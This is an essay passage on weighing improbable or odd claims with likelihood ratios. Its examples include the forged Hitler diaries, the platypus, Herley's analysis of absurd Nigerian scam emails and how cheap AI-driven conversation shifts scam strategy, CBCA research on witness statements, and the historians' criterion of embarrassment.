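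### What each volume cost the forger

In his question, Trevor-Roper assumed that writing sixty volumes was a burden and that a forger would want to get away with as few as possible. Harris, who drew on the prosecution evidence and Stern's internal inquiry, gives figures that show it was not a burden. Once Kujau had done the research, a volume took him four and a half hours on average. When he ran out of old school notebooks in the summer of 1981, he went to East Berlin and bought 22 more for 3.50 marks each.

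Kujau copied much of the text, taking page after page from his favourite source, a two-volume edition of Hitler's speeches and proclamations. The historian Max Domarus had published it in 1962 and arranged it as a day-by-day record. One diary entry, for July 1940, lists promotions in the armed forces for five pages. The diary volumes were also short, at about 1,000 words each.

At Harris's figure of four and a half hours each, 62 volumes would take about 280 hours to write, or seven weeks of full-time work. The court found that Kujau received 1.5 million marks, which is about 24,000 marks a volume and more than 5,000 marks for each hour of writing. Harris's figure leaves out research, but even if that took ten times as long as the writing, Kujau made nearly 500 marks an hour. Stopping at six volumes would not have served his purpose, because he made money from each one and his customer wanted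 more.

The collection's growth should have worried the buyers. Kujau had first offered 27 diaries. Shortly after his trip to East Berlin, he told Heidemann that there were more than anyone had thought. A real crash would have left a fixed number of books, though villagers might have handed them over slowly. A forger could keep producing more for as long as the buyers kept paying. So the growth was at least as likely if the diaries were forged as if they were real, and it gave the buyers no reason to trust them.

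Heidemann also raised the price. He told the company that a volume now cost 100,000 marks instead of 85,000, and then 200,000, because the general had more officials to bribe. Harris reports that this increased the managers' confidence. One of them later explained that they had expected it, since a seller who knows that a buyer owns part of a collection can charge more for the rest. But Stern was the one paying, and honest and dishonest sellers are equally happy to take a buyer's money, so the amount a buyer has spent is not evidence of the seller's honesty. The spending did give the managers a strong motive to keep believing, since by then it would have been very embarrassing to stop.

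Kujau needed to convince only one rich person. Garton Ash (1983) mentions in *The forgery trail* that in a poll taken in the days before the official announcement, only six per cent of Stern's readers thought the diaries genuine. Some deceivers, such as the senders of certain scam emails, do better when most people disbelieve them.

Unlike honest sellers, forgers risk making a mistake that exposes them, and this risk grows with every page. Suppose a competent examiner has a 5% chance of finding a fatal error in any one forged volume, while a genuine volume always passes. A forgery of six volumes would survive a full examination about 74% of the time, but one of sixty would survive less than 5% of the time. If examiners had checked all sixty volumes and found nothing wrong, the likelihood ratio in favor of authenticity would have been above 20, and the archive's size would have been strong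 evidence that it was genuine.

But nobody had thoroughly examined the whole archive. For the handwriting tests, Stern cut one page out of one volume and sent it to experts with a few loose documents, without telling them that diaries existed. Trevor-Roper and Weinberg had half a day each. Kujau therefore ran about the same risk with sixty volumes as he would have with six. Garton Ash reasoned that a perfect forgery might be possible, but surely not one this large, so a group of specialists with the complete archive and enough time could almost certainly have reached a convincing verdict. Stern treated the diaries' size as a reason to skip such an examination, although it was a good reason to expect that one would settle the matter.

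### Fit and oddity

The diaries were also convincing because they sounded right. Roddy Matthews (2010), in *Hugh Trevor-Roper*, a review of Adam Sisman's biography, writes that the forgeries fitted so well with what people knew about Hitler that Trevor-Roper first took this as a mark of authenticity. He considered only later that it might also be a sign of fraud.

He was right to reconsider. A genuine diary would agree with the published record of Hitler's days, but so would a forgery copied from it. Agreement was about equally likely either way, so it was nearly worthless as evidence. Garton Ash wrote before the exposure that a forger who knew the history of the period well could have invented everything in the extracts.

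Defenders of the diaries also treated conflicts with the historical record as evidence of authenticity. One volume had Hitler approving in advance the flight that his deputy, Rudolf Hess, made to Britain in 1941. Trevor-Roper knew from Albert Speer, who had been outside the study door, that Hitler let out an almost animal cry when he heard the news. On the plane to Zurich, Trevor-Roper dismissed Stern's version as rubbish, but after visiting the bank he wrote that historians might have to revise the standard accounts. Stern's editors went further and said that large parts of the history of the Third Reich needed rewriting, according to DW's *How a German magazine fell for fake Hitler diaries* (2023). When a former SS general told Heidemann that Hitler had not made certain barracks visits described in the diaries, Heidemann suggested that Hitler had written down what he planned to do.

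Any one of these explanations might have been correct, because real documents sometimes overturn what historians believe. But agreement and disagreement with the record cannot both raise the probability of the same claim. Suppose an investigator thinks it 50% likely that the diaries are real, and expects an even chance that a given entry will match the record. If a match would raise her to 70%, a mismatch must lower her to 30%, because the average of the two must equal the 50% she started with. If she would go up to 70% in either case, the entry is not evidence, and she should be at 70% before she reads it.

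Different features of a document can still count in its favour, so it would have been consistent to argue that the diaries were credible both because they were vast and because they matched the record. But someone who counts a match as confirmation has to count a mismatch as a problem, and decide before looking how serious it would be.

A better test of fit is to compare a document with facts that a forger could not easily have looked up. In *Revealing the Forged Hitler Diaries*, Josef Henke describes how he and his colleague Klaus Oldenhage did this at the Federal Archives, working separately to avoid influencing each other. They found that the entries on new laws contained only what newspapers had printed at the time, and nothing about secret decisions that historians had since learned of from government files. In the entry for 9 January 1934, Hitler tries to stop President Hindenburg from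 sparing Marinus van der Lubbe, the Dutchman condemned for burning the Reichstag. Reich Chancellery records show that Hindenburg had refused mercy three days earlier.

### Whitener in the paper and mistakes from a book

Stern did have the handwriting on some of the documents examined in 1982, by a Swiss expert, an American expert and a German police laboratory, and all three attributed it to Hitler. The Swiss and American experts shared a source of error, because the samples of "genuine" Hitler handwriting that Stern gave them included pieces from Heidemann's own collection, which Kujau had also forged. They were partly comparing Kujau's forgeries with each other. The police had authentic samples from the Federal Archives and were still mistaken, and Henke grants that the imitation was skilful.

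In July 1982 the Federal Archives sent nine of Stern's loose documents to the federal criminal police for testing. The work was slow. On 28 March 1983 an expert there told Henke, with Heidemann in the room, that the paper of at least one sheet might contain whiteners unknown in Hitler's lifetime. The expert wanted a second opinion from a paper chemist, but Stern announced the diaries less than four weeks later without waiting for it.

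After the press conference Stern let Henke take three complete volumes, and a week later the archives had preliminary results. The paper fluoresced under ultraviolet light, as paper with modern whitener does, and the binding of the volume on Hess contained a polyester that nobody made before 1953. Evidence of this kind has a very large likelihood ratio, because post-war polyester is almost certain to turn up somewhere in a careless forgery but could be in a wartime book only if somebody rebound it or the laboratory made an error.

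The text gave the forger away just as clearly. When four more volumes arrived, Henke and Oldenhage realised that the writer had relied on Domarus and on the Nazi party newspaper, and had repeated many of their mistakes. Although a genuine diary could also have had the correct dates, one written in the 1930s could not have copied mistakes from Domarus's book, which was published in 1962. Kujau also made his own errors. In 1937 Hitler sent a telegram congratulating General Ritter von Epp on the fiftieth anniversary of his joining the army. Kujau reversed this and had von Epp congratulate Hitler, who was only 48.

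The forgery could have been exposed much sooner. Harris estimates that if Stern had taken its sample page to a practising forensic scientist in the spring of 1982, such as Julius Grant in London, it would have learned within five hours that the paper was post-war. Johnson (1983), in *Rupert of the Rhine*, points out that Grant had needed ten minutes to expose the supposed diaries of Mussolini, because a portion dated 1925 was on paper from a mill that opened in 1930. The Sunday Times had commissioned that test and was now buying Hitler's diaries, but it didn't call Grant in until the week the fraud collapsed. Henke wrote that, from a scholar's point of view, exposing the diaries was "not very difficult", and that any historian who knew the period could have done it.

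### The platypus

Experts have also suspected a hoax where there was none. In 1799 George Shaw, a naturalist at the British Museum, published a description of a dried platypus skin from New South Wales. It had the fur of a small mammal and what looked like a duck's bill. Shaw wrote that at first sight it suggested "some deceptive preparation by artificial means", and admitted he almost doubted his own eyes.

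Telling him that no hoaxer would invent such an absurd animal would have been a poor argument, because hoaxers of the time invented absurd animals for a living. Craftsmen in Asia sewed parts of monkeys to the tails of fish, and sailors brought the results home as mermaids. Reports of impossible-looking creatures were often false because strange specimens sold well, so a buyer should have been wary of a duck-billed mammal.

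Shaw soaked the skin until its parts moved freely, examined the place where the bill met the head, and found no sign that anyone had attached it. That was good evidence, though a very skilled craftsman might conceivably have hidden the work from him. Whole animals preserved in spirits soon followed, and the surgeon Everard Home dissected some and published a detailed anatomy in 1802. A hoaxer might have sewn a bill onto a skin, but could not have given it nerves and blood vessels that ran back into the skull.

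Aboriginal Australians told European naturalists that the platypus laid eggs. The naturalists found this hard to believe and argued about it for most of the nineteenth century. A specimen again convinced them that the claim was true. In 1884 the zoologist William Caldwell shot a female that had just laid one egg and had a second still inside her.

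## Scam emails written to be unbelievable

Some fraudsters may earn more because most people disbelieve them. In the best-known case, a stranger emails to ask for help moving a fortune out of Nigeria and offers a share of it. Anyone who agrees is told to pay fees first, and the fortune never arrives. By about 2012 the story was a stock joke on American television, yet scammers kept sending the emails and naming Nigeria in them.

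*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) argues that the absurdity of these emails helps scammers by keeping away people who would waste their time. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, found that 51% of the emails catalogued on one website gave Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named some other West African country. Scammers who invent the rest of the story could just as easily claim to be writing from Portugal or New Jersey. If Herley is right, the reverse-plausibility argument fails here because it wrongly assumes that these liars want everyone to believe them.

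### The scammer's false positives

Sending a million emails costs a scammer almost nothing, and someone who laughs and deletes the email takes up none of his time. His work begins when someone replies, because he then has to write back, perhaps for weeks, and sometimes phone. For him, a true positive is a person who replies and eventually pays, while a false positive is a person who replies, takes up his time and backs out before paying.

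Let d be the share of the population who would pay if he pursued them, which Herley calls the density of viable victims. Let G be the net gain from each of them, and C the cost of pursuing someone who doesn't pay. If he pursues a fraction t of the viable people and a fraction f of everyone else, his expected profit per person in the population is

d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C

When d is tiny, the second term covers almost everyone, so even a small f can eliminate the profit. Pursuing everybody makes money only if d is greater than C / (G + C). If one person in 100 would pay, for example, G has to be more than 99 times C. For the Nigerian email, Herley guessed that perhaps one person in 10,000 or 100,000, or even fewer, would pay.

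The scammer therefore has to choose whom to pursue. Herley imagines the scammer scoring each person on how promising they look and pursuing those above some threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false positives, but it also leaves out more people who would have paid. When viable victims become rarer, the most profitable threshold also rises, so the scammer has to ignore a larger share of them.

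The second loss can be very large. In one of Herley's examples, G is 100 times C, and the scammer can tell a random viable person from a random non-viable one 90% of the time. If the density of viable people falls tenfold, from one in 100,000 to one in a million, the number of victims he finds falls about a thousandfold. The effect is milder when victims are common. If G is nine times C and the density falls from one in ten to one in 100, he finds about 24 times fewer victims.

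A scammer with little money has to be even choosier. If each failed attempt costs $20 and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a scammer who starts with $10,000 has a 60% chance of running out before he finds his first victim.

The scammer can't tell from a list of addresses who is gullible, so he uses the email to find out. People who have seen the story before, search for it online or ask a sensible relative drop out before he has put any work into them. A reply to an absurd email is some evidence of gullibility, since few sceptics would bother to send one. Herley thought a more sober email would draw more replies, including more from people who would eventually pay, but would make the scammer less money.

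### Two emails compared

Suppose, for example, that following up a reply costs a scammer $20 on average, and that each victim brings in $1,500.

| | Believable email | Absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 60 |
| Victims | 10 | 8 |
| Income | $15,000 | $12,000 |
| Cost of follow-up | $20,000 | $1,200 |
| Profit | −$5,000 | $10,800 |

The believable email brings in 940 more replies than the absurd one but only two more victims. The scammer makes $3,000 from those two together but spends $18,800 finding them.

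In the first section's toy model, this scammer would have a negative k, because a claim's improbability makes him more likely to use it. He hopes to hear from people who decide that the email must be real because no con man would be stupid enough to mention Nigeria.

### Screening or copying

Herley showed only that an absurd scam email could be more profitable than a believable one. He had no figures for what different emails earn and no evidence of what scammers were thinking.

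A rival explanation is that scammers copy each other. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* suggests that the first scammers were Nigerians who did well, and that their friends and relatives used the same script. That would explain why so many of the other emails in Herley's count named countries nearby. Scammers also have practical reasons to name Nigeria. Some victims travel there to check, and a local gang can show them documents, an office and a man posing as a minister, which would be hard to arrange in Romania. Herley also counted emails rather than victims. Novices may send most of the Nigerian emails and earn almost nothing, while a few scammers with better stories make most of the money.

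Scam emails are often copied. Scammers reuse a successful story with only minor changes, according to *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026). In *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, Lu and Butler (2026) found copied messages that promise fame and $50 million to anyone who joins the Illuminati and pays an advance fee.

Both explanations could be true. Herley thought scammers were more likely to find their best strategy by trial and error than by analysis. If they copy whatever made money, and absurd emails made money by screening out doubters, screening would explain why the script survived even if no sender knew why it worked. But if novices copy the script out of habit and lose money on it, Herley is wrong. Records of the hours spent and money earned on each kind of email would settle the question.

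Herley's assumption that conversations take scammers a lot of effort is easier to support. Scammers who rely on conversation sometimes spend weeks or months building a victim's trust, according to *Victim as a Service* (2025). But his model leaves out a drawback of absurd emails, which is that a spam filter may stop them before anyone reads them. John Hardin, who contributed to the spam filter SpamAssassin, noted in a comment on Schneier (2012), *Far-Fetched Scams Separate the Gullible from Everyone Else*, that software can easily detect comical nonsense.

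False reports of an improbable fortune are common whether scammers are screening recipients or copying old scripts, because a scammer who copies isn't looking for the most believable story either. The difference therefore matters little to a recipient.

### When conversation gets cheaper

Herley's explanation depends on follow-up being expensive. In the example above, the believable email earns more than the absurd one once follow-up costs less than about $3.19 a reply. At $1 a reply, the believable email earns $14,000 and the absurd one earns $11,940. If Herley is right, scammers who can leave the conversation to a language model should write more believable openings. Schneier and Raghavan (2023) predicted this in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, arguing that far more people would fall for a subtle, flexible scammer than would believe in a generous king of Nigeria.

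Believable openings have become much more common, at least in text messages. Lu and Butler collected 175,430 scam exchanges that people posted on Reddit between June 2020 and December 2025. Scams that try to start a conversation, for instance with a job offer or a text apparently meant for someone else, grew by about 100% a year, while scams that rely on a link grew by 57%. Conversational scams rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became widely available.

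The growth fits the prediction but doesn't show that AI caused it. Lu and Butler could not tell which messages a model had written, and some of the growth may come from people reporting more scams. "Wrong number" texts also predate ChatGPT, with 475 examples from 2020 alone.

Scammers were already using forced labour to hold long conversations cheaply. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2026) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them survivors of human trafficking. A typical scam there opens with a "wrong number" text, continues with weeks of friendship or romance and ends in a fake cryptocurrency investment. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

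Larger gains per victim favour believable openings, as cheaper follow-up does. The believable email in the example does better once each victim brings in more than $9,400, even at $20 a reply. Herley's model therefore predicts believable openings for these scams even without AI.

Scammers now use AI heavily. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 into 2025 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They routinely used it to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. None described a scam that software ran from start to finish, and insiders said trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for access to a model. But AI can help each worker reach more people. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) describes a man trafficked to Myanmar who used software built on American AI models. He chatted with more than 100 people in a typical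 shift and targeted about 50,000 in a month.

These scammers still screen people, but during the conversation. One worker told Gressel and colleagues that he had to find out each target's job, family background and investment experience in the first few chats, so his team could decide whether to continue. Operators drop people who have little money, keep raising doubts or rarely reply. Scammers can start conversations with sceptics and drop them later if each conversation takes little enough effort.

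Software may also be better than people at talking to victims. In an experiment by Gressel and colleagues, 22 volunteers texted for a week with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI but only 18% for the human. The study was small, the two partners recommended different apps, and the human partners had only six hours of training, so the size of the gap may not carry over to real scams. Still, the result gives scammers little reason to fear that they would lose victims by automating.

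Email has changed less. *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), by Barracuda and researchers from Columbia and the University of Chicago, put the AI-written share of spam at 51% by April 2025. The share was 14% for emails that target a senior person in a company, often to request a wire transfer. The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer errors, but were no more urgent in tone. The lead author, Wei Hao, said in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) that attackers were improving the quality of their emails "rather than altering attack strategies". This is only a weak test of Herley's model, since most spam does not lead to a conversation that takes up much of the scammer's time.

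Personal details also make an email more believable, and AI has made them easy to add. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, an experiment with 7,700 participants, found that emails a model had tailored to each person got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. But people who click don't necessarily go on to pay, and nobody seems to have measured whether scammers choose more believable stories when their own follow-up costs fall. So the shift Herley's model implies has happened in text-message scams, but cheap labour, larger gains and better spam filters could each account for some of it.

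Even fully automated scammers would need to screen the people who reply, because defenders now run AI decoys that pose as victims. To collect money, a scammer has to reveal a bank account or a cryptocurrency wallet, which the defenders can then report. Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, simulated a contest between automated scammers and such decoys, and found that scamming becomes unprofitable once decoys are common enough. Herley had suggested in 2012 that adding fake victims would hurt scammers badly, because it lowers the density of real ones. An absurd story doesn't screen out decoys, because they will answer any message. Decoys therefore give scammers a reason to test people during the conversation, but no reason to return to implausible stories like the Nigerian prince.

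### What the deceiver wants, and from whom

The user with the meteorite assumed that a liar would want every reader to believe her claim. That is a reasonable assumption about insurance fraud, where the liar has to convince one insurer and gets nothing if it refuses, but it is wrong about someone who writes to millions of people and needs only eight of them to believe the story. To estimate the false-report rate, a listener has to ask what a deceiver would want and from whom, including how many people will hear the story and what the deceiver loses when one of them doubts it. If a user shows an assistant an email about a Nigerian fortune and says it is too ridiculous to be a scam, the assistant should consider that a great many people with no fortune send that email.

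The same question applies to believable messages, such as a text asking whether this is Mary's number. The text is plausible because people do mistype numbers. Suppose an honest person sends one such text a year and a scam worker sends 50,000 a month. Half of all these texts would then be fraudulent if there were one scam worker for every 600,000 honest people.

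## Odd and self-damaging details in witness statements

Suppose a woman tells the police that a man robbed her on the stairs of a car park. She adds that he was carrying a birthday cake, that she can't remember what he said, and that she knows how strange this sounds. None of this helps her case, but a detective might believe her because he thinks a liar would have left it out. Here the reverse-plausibility argument is about the details of the story, while the main claim, a robbery, is ordinary. Psychologists have tested this version of the argument for decades, partly because some courts rely on it.

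### Nineteen signs of a remembered event

Most of the research concerns a method that grew out of German trials for child sexual abuse, in which the child's word was often the only evidence. In 1954 Germany's highest criminal court ruled that courts could call in psychologists to assess such testimony. Udo Undeutsch, a psychologist who did this work, held that a statement drawn from memory differs in content and quality from an invented one. His successors call this the Undeutsch hypothesis. In 1989 Max Steller and Günter Köhnken merged several practitioners' lists of criteria into Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA), which has 19.

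A trained rater looks for the criteria in the transcript of an interview, preferably one in which the witness told the story freely. Each criterion the rater finds counts in the statement's favour, but a missing one doesn't show that the witness is lying, since an honest witness may be very young, have little to describe or not want to talk.

In a 2015 meta-analysis of 20 publications on children's statements, Amado, Arce and Fariña calculated how well each criterion separates true statements from false ones. The table gives their results as effect sizes, which here measure the gap between the average true statement and the average false one in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

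| Group | Criteria | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| General characteristics | Logical structure; unstructured telling; quantity of details | 0.52 to 0.87 |
| Specific contents | Links to time and place; interactions; reproduced conversation; unexpected complications | 0.33 to 0.78 |
| Peculiarities | Unusual details; superfluous details; details the witness reports accurately but misunderstands; related outside events; the witness's state of mind; the offender's state of mind | 0.21 to 0.52 |
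| Motivation | Spontaneous corrections; admitting lack of memory; doubting one's own testimony; self-deprecation; pardoning the offender | 0.17 to 0.25 |
| The offence | Details characteristic of the offence | 1.40 |

The last figure is probably too high. It is based on five results, and one of the field studies contains a typing error that changes an effect of about 0.4 to 1.9.

Köhnken gave two reasons why liars might produce fewer of these features. First, inventing a story is hard work, so liars fall back on their general idea of how such events go, which wouldn't include an odd detail like a birthday cake at a robbery. Second, liars manage the impression they make and leave out whatever they think sounds dishonest. The five motivational criteria are based on this second reason. Researchers describe these criteria as contrary to the stereotype of truthfulness, because people expect an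 honest witness to be sure of herself and to remember everything.

Only the second reason matches the claim that a liar would have said something more believable. The cake can be evidence of honesty even if no liar would be afraid to mention it, as long as few would think of it.

### How much the odd details add

The total CBCA score distinguishes true statements from false ones fairly well. Amado and colleagues put its effect size at 0.79, which means that a randomly chosen true statement outscores a randomly chosen false one about 71% of the time. The five motivational criteria do much worse. Admitting lack of memory had the smallest effect of all 19 criteria, at 0.17, and the best of the five reached only 0.25. These correspond to about 55% and 57%, where chance is 50%. The effects also varied so much between studies that Amado and colleagues did not think they would hold in general. In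 a 2016 follow-up on adults, self-deprecation and pardoning the offender had almost no effect (0.04 and −0.02).

Unusual details had a small effect too, and in one of the studies the effect was reversed. Part of the problem is that people disagree about what is unusual. In a 2016 study, three experienced raters in Geneva scored 60 children's statements, and their agreement on unusual details was close to zero. So two detectives who both believe that nobody would invent an unusual detail may have different details in mind.

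It helps to convert these findings into likelihood ratios. *Sensory information in children's statements of sexual abuse* compares 62 statements that experts judged credible with 34 that they did not:

| Criterion | Credible statements | Non-credible statements | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual details | 24.2% | 14.7% | 1.6 |
| Admitting lack of memory | 27.4% | 26.5% | 1.0 |
| Doubting one's own testimony | 17.7% | 14.7% | 1.2 |
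| Self-deprecation | 19.4% | 5.9% | 3.3 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the ratio of 3.3 depends on only two of the 34 non-credible statements. The ratios may also be too high, since the experts could have used the criteria to decide which statements were credible.

Admitting a lack of memory may count against a witness, depending on how she does it. Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity*, pooled 14 studies, all of which used a coding scheme that Vrij's own group had introduced. Liars gave more justifications for not providing information, with an effect between 0.37 and 0.50. One such justification is saying there isn't much to tell about a bungee jump because it was over so quickly. A liar wants to say little but worries that a bare "I don't remember"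 sounds suspicious, so he adds a reason. Admitting that she forgot what the robber said makes the woman in the car park slightly more believable, but perhaps not if she explains at length why anyone would have forgotten.

Complications were the most useful feature in those 14 studies. These are events that make a story less simple, such as missing a friend who was waiting at another entrance. Truth-tellers reported more of them, with an effect size of 0.51 to 0.62. Few complications are hard to believe or harmful to the speaker. Liars seem to report fewer because inventing them takes effort and liars prefer to keep their stories simple.

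Oberlader, Naefgen and colleagues (2016), in *Validity of Content-Based Techniques to Distinguish True and Fabricated Statements*, pooled 56 studies of CBCA and a similar method called Reality Monitoring, which looks for sensory and contextual detail. They found that the full CBCA list did better than any partial one. The overall effect size was 1.03, which, according to *Proposing immersive virtual reality scenarios for validating verbal content analysis methods*, means that raters would accept almost 70% of true statements and 30% of false ones.

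The likelihood ratio for a statement that passes is therefore about 2.3. That would raise an even chance of truth to about 70%, which is useful to a detective, but it would raise a one-in-a-million chance to only about 2.3 in a million. Someone who says "nobody would make that up" usually relies on one or two criteria rather than all 19, and often on the weakest.

### Finding out which statements were true

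These figures depend on knowing which witnesses told the truth. Researchers know this in experiments because they told some participants to lie, but the participants have little at stake. The stakes are high in real cases, but researchers often can't be sure who told the truth. Amado and colleagues found an effect size of 0.56 in experiments and 2.71 in field studies. If the second figure were right, a true statement would outscore a false one 97% of the time, which would make CBCA one of the best lie detection methods known.

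Much of that gap probably comes from how researchers in the field studies decided which statements were true. Some treated a conviction or a confession as proof. But courts listen to CBCA experts. In Spanish cases that Amado and colleagues cite, 93.3% of defendants were convicted when the expert's report supported the witness, and all were acquitted when it didn't. Checking CBCA against such verdicts therefore partly checks it against itself. Oberlader and colleagues explain that confessions have a similar defect, because a guilty man is more likely to confess when the child's statement is detailed and convincing. If the statement is poor, he may deny the abuse, and the researcher may then classify a true statement as doubtful.

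Stricter studies have to discard most of their cases. A British team that published in 2011 started with 176 police cases and kept only 31. It accepted a statement as true only if it had at least three kinds of support, one of which had to be medical evidence, a video of the event or another witness whom the child didn't know.

Sporer, Hauch and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of Field Studies on Criteria-Based Content Analysis*, included only studies that met strict standards of this kind. They found that individual criteria had much larger effects than most signs of deception in earlier meta-analyses, and that they worked about equally well for abuse allegations and for other personal experiences. But the effects varied with the share of true statements in a sample.

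Better field studies still support CBCA as a whole, but they add little support for counting self-damaging remarks as a sign of truth. In 12 sound field studies, six on abuse and six on events such as childbirth and traffic accidents, the total score separated true statements from false ones with an effect size of about 1. The weakest criteria were again doubting one's own testimony, self-deprecation and pardoning the offender. Of these three, only self-deprecation distinguished true statements from false ones, and only in the studies that were not about abuse.

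Liars do not seem to avoid self-damaging remarks much more than honest people do. This may be because honest witnesses also want people to believe them. If they share the liar's idea of what sounds honest, they too will hide their doubts and the gaps in their memory.

### Truthful stories usually sound more plausible

True stories tend to sound more plausible than false ones, which one might not expect if odd details were a strong sign of honesty. In 2003 Bella DePaulo and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 158 possible signs of deception, most of which were nearly worthless. Plausibility had an effect of 0.23 in favour of truth-tellers. That is small, but it ranked eighth among the 50 signs that researchers had tested more than five times.

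Vrij, Deeb and colleagues (2021), in *Plausibility*, found larger effects when they reanalysed five of their own experiments, with 885 participants in all. Some participants described a real trip, theft or memorable event, or a trip they were about to make, and others invented one. Raters judged on a seven-point scale how likely it was that events had happened as described. They rated the truthful accounts as more plausible in every experiment, with effects from 0.71 to 1.18, and plausibility separated truth-tellers from liars better than any other sign the team had measured.

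Even so, they advise against using plausibility to judge honesty for now, because they can't tell practitioners how to assess it. Raters rely on their own sense of what is normal, which differs from person to person. The team tried to replace this impression with counts of details, complications and sources that an investigator could check. Together these counts explained about 37% of the variation in plausibility ratings on average, so most of what the raters were responding to remains unknown.

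The same analysis shows that odd details and plausibility are compatible, since people who reported more complications sounded more plausible. Broken air conditioning, a wrong entrance or a lost suitcase departs from the ideal holiday, but listeners know from their own holidays that such things happen, and a story in which everything went smoothly can be harder to believe.

An odd purpose for the whole trip is different from an odd detail within it. One participant, a businessman travelling from Tokyo, pretended that he was going to Barcelona for a weekend break. He named the attractions he would visit, described complications in planning the trip and could show a hotel reservation. His statement was good by the usual criteria, but the trip he described meant flying from Japan to Spain and back for less than 48 hours of sightseeing. Vrij and colleagues compare him to the two Russians suspected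 of the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, who said they had travelled from Moscow for a 43-hour visit to see the city's cathedral.

### An odd detail and an incredible claim

A minor oddity makes a story only slightly less believable, because real events are full of them. Suppose one real robber in 10,000 carries a birthday cake, and his victim always mentions it. Suppose also that only one in 50,000 people who invent a robbery would add a cake. The cake then has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favor of the robbery, which raises an even chance that it happened to about 83%. The detective is asking whether this robbery happened, not how often robbers carry cakes. Almost any particular detail of a real robbery is unlikely, but some unlikely detail was bound to turn up, as with the hundred coin flips.

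The result depends on how often liars would add the cake. If one in 5,000 would, perhaps because they have heard that odd details are convincing, the ratio is 0.5 and the cake counts against her. The measured ratio of 1.6 suggests that the average unusual detail is only slightly more common in true stories than in false ones.

When the central claim is the incredible part, its improbability goes into the prior. Suppose the woman with the meteorite adds that the rock landed in the cat's litter tray and that she first blamed the boy next door. People remember details like these and seldom invent them. If the two details are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 1.6, they make her claim about two and a half times as likely, which barely narrows the gap in probability between a meteorite and a storm.

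The experiments did not directly test claims like hers. Their truth-tellers described trips, thefts and births, so nobody has measured whether true meteorite stories sound better or worse than false ones. The findings support the modest reading of the reverse-plausibility argument, that a report can be some evidence for a claim, but they support it only where the claim was fairly likely anyway.

CBCA also cannot detect an honest mistake, because the mistake begins with a real experience. If the rock was a lump of slag that fell from a passing lorry, the woman would describe the noise, the dust and the cat just as well as if it had come from space.

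### Embarrassing admissions

Historians use a stricter version of the argument that applies only to details an author had reason to hide. Their standard example is the baptism of Jesus. In the Gospel of Mark, John the Baptist offers baptism for the forgiveness of sins, and Jesus comes to him for it. This was awkward for Christians, who held that Jesus was sinless and greater than John. In Matthew, John objects that Jesus ought to be baptising him. Luke reports John's imprisonment before mentioning the baptism and does not say who performed it, and the Gospel of John leaves the baptism out. John Meier, a Catholic priest and biblical scholar, argued in the first volume of *A Marginal Jew* (1991) that the early church would hardly have invented a story that caused it so much trouble. He called this test the criterion of embarrassment.

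The criterion of embarrassment can be powerful if the author really was embarrassed. Suppose a writer would include an embarrassing event 20% of the time if it happened and invent it 0.5% of the time, for a likelihood ratio of 40. For an event that suited him, the figures might be 60% and 10%, for a ratio of only 6. Embarrassment lowers both probabilities, because writers also leave out awkward truths, but it should lower the chance of invention more.

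It is hard to know what embarrassed someone who lived two thousand years ago, as Meier himself warned. In Mark, Jesus cries out on the cross to ask why God has forsaken him. Early Christians may have found the cry fitting, because it is the opening of Psalm 22, a prayer that ends in praise, and they read Jesus's death in the light of such texts. To a modern reader, it can sound like a confession of despair that no believer would make up. Even the baptism is a less secure example than it looks, because Mark shows no discomfort with it and has the heavens open and a voice call Jesus a beloved son. Matthew's discomfort shows that the story was circulating before he wrote, but not that Mark or his sources would have been reluctant to invent it.

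Even a small doubt about whether the event embarrassed the author greatly reduces the ratio. If the historian in the example is 90% sure that it did, and it otherwise suited the author, the ratio falls from 40 to about 17. If the historian is only 50% sure, the ratio falls below 8. As with honest mistakes, a small chance that the author was happy to invent the story can account for most of the probability that it is false.

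Lawyers can often tell how a statement could have harmed the speaker. American federal courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception when the speaker can't testify and the statement was so damaging to his finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it. This test concerns only the speaker's belief, so it doesn't guard against honest mistakes. When a statement offered in a criminal case exposes the speaker to prosecution, the rule also requires corroboration.

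In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court narrowed the exception. Police had caught a courier with 19 kilograms of cocaine in his car. He admitted transporting it and said it belonged to a man named Williamson. The admission hurt him, but naming Williamson may have helped him, since police and prosecutors often go easier on people who cooperate. The Court held that the exception covers only the remarks that themselves incriminate the speaker, and observed that mixing falsehood with truth is one of the most effective ways to lie.

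The same distinction applies to the woman with the meteorite. If she volunteered that her garage roof had been rotten for years, she would put her payout at risk, so her statement would be good evidence that the roof was rotten, but not that a meteorite fell through it. She loses nothing by remarking that her story sounds incredible, so that remark is not a statement against her interest.

Some people also make false admissions that could harm them. About 200 people confessed to the 1932 kidnapping of the aviator Charles Lindbergh's baby son, although the crime could carry the death penalty. Some false confessors want attention and some are ill. Famous crimes attract far more of them than obscure ones do, so a confession to a famous crime can be weaker evidence.

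### Language models as lie detectors

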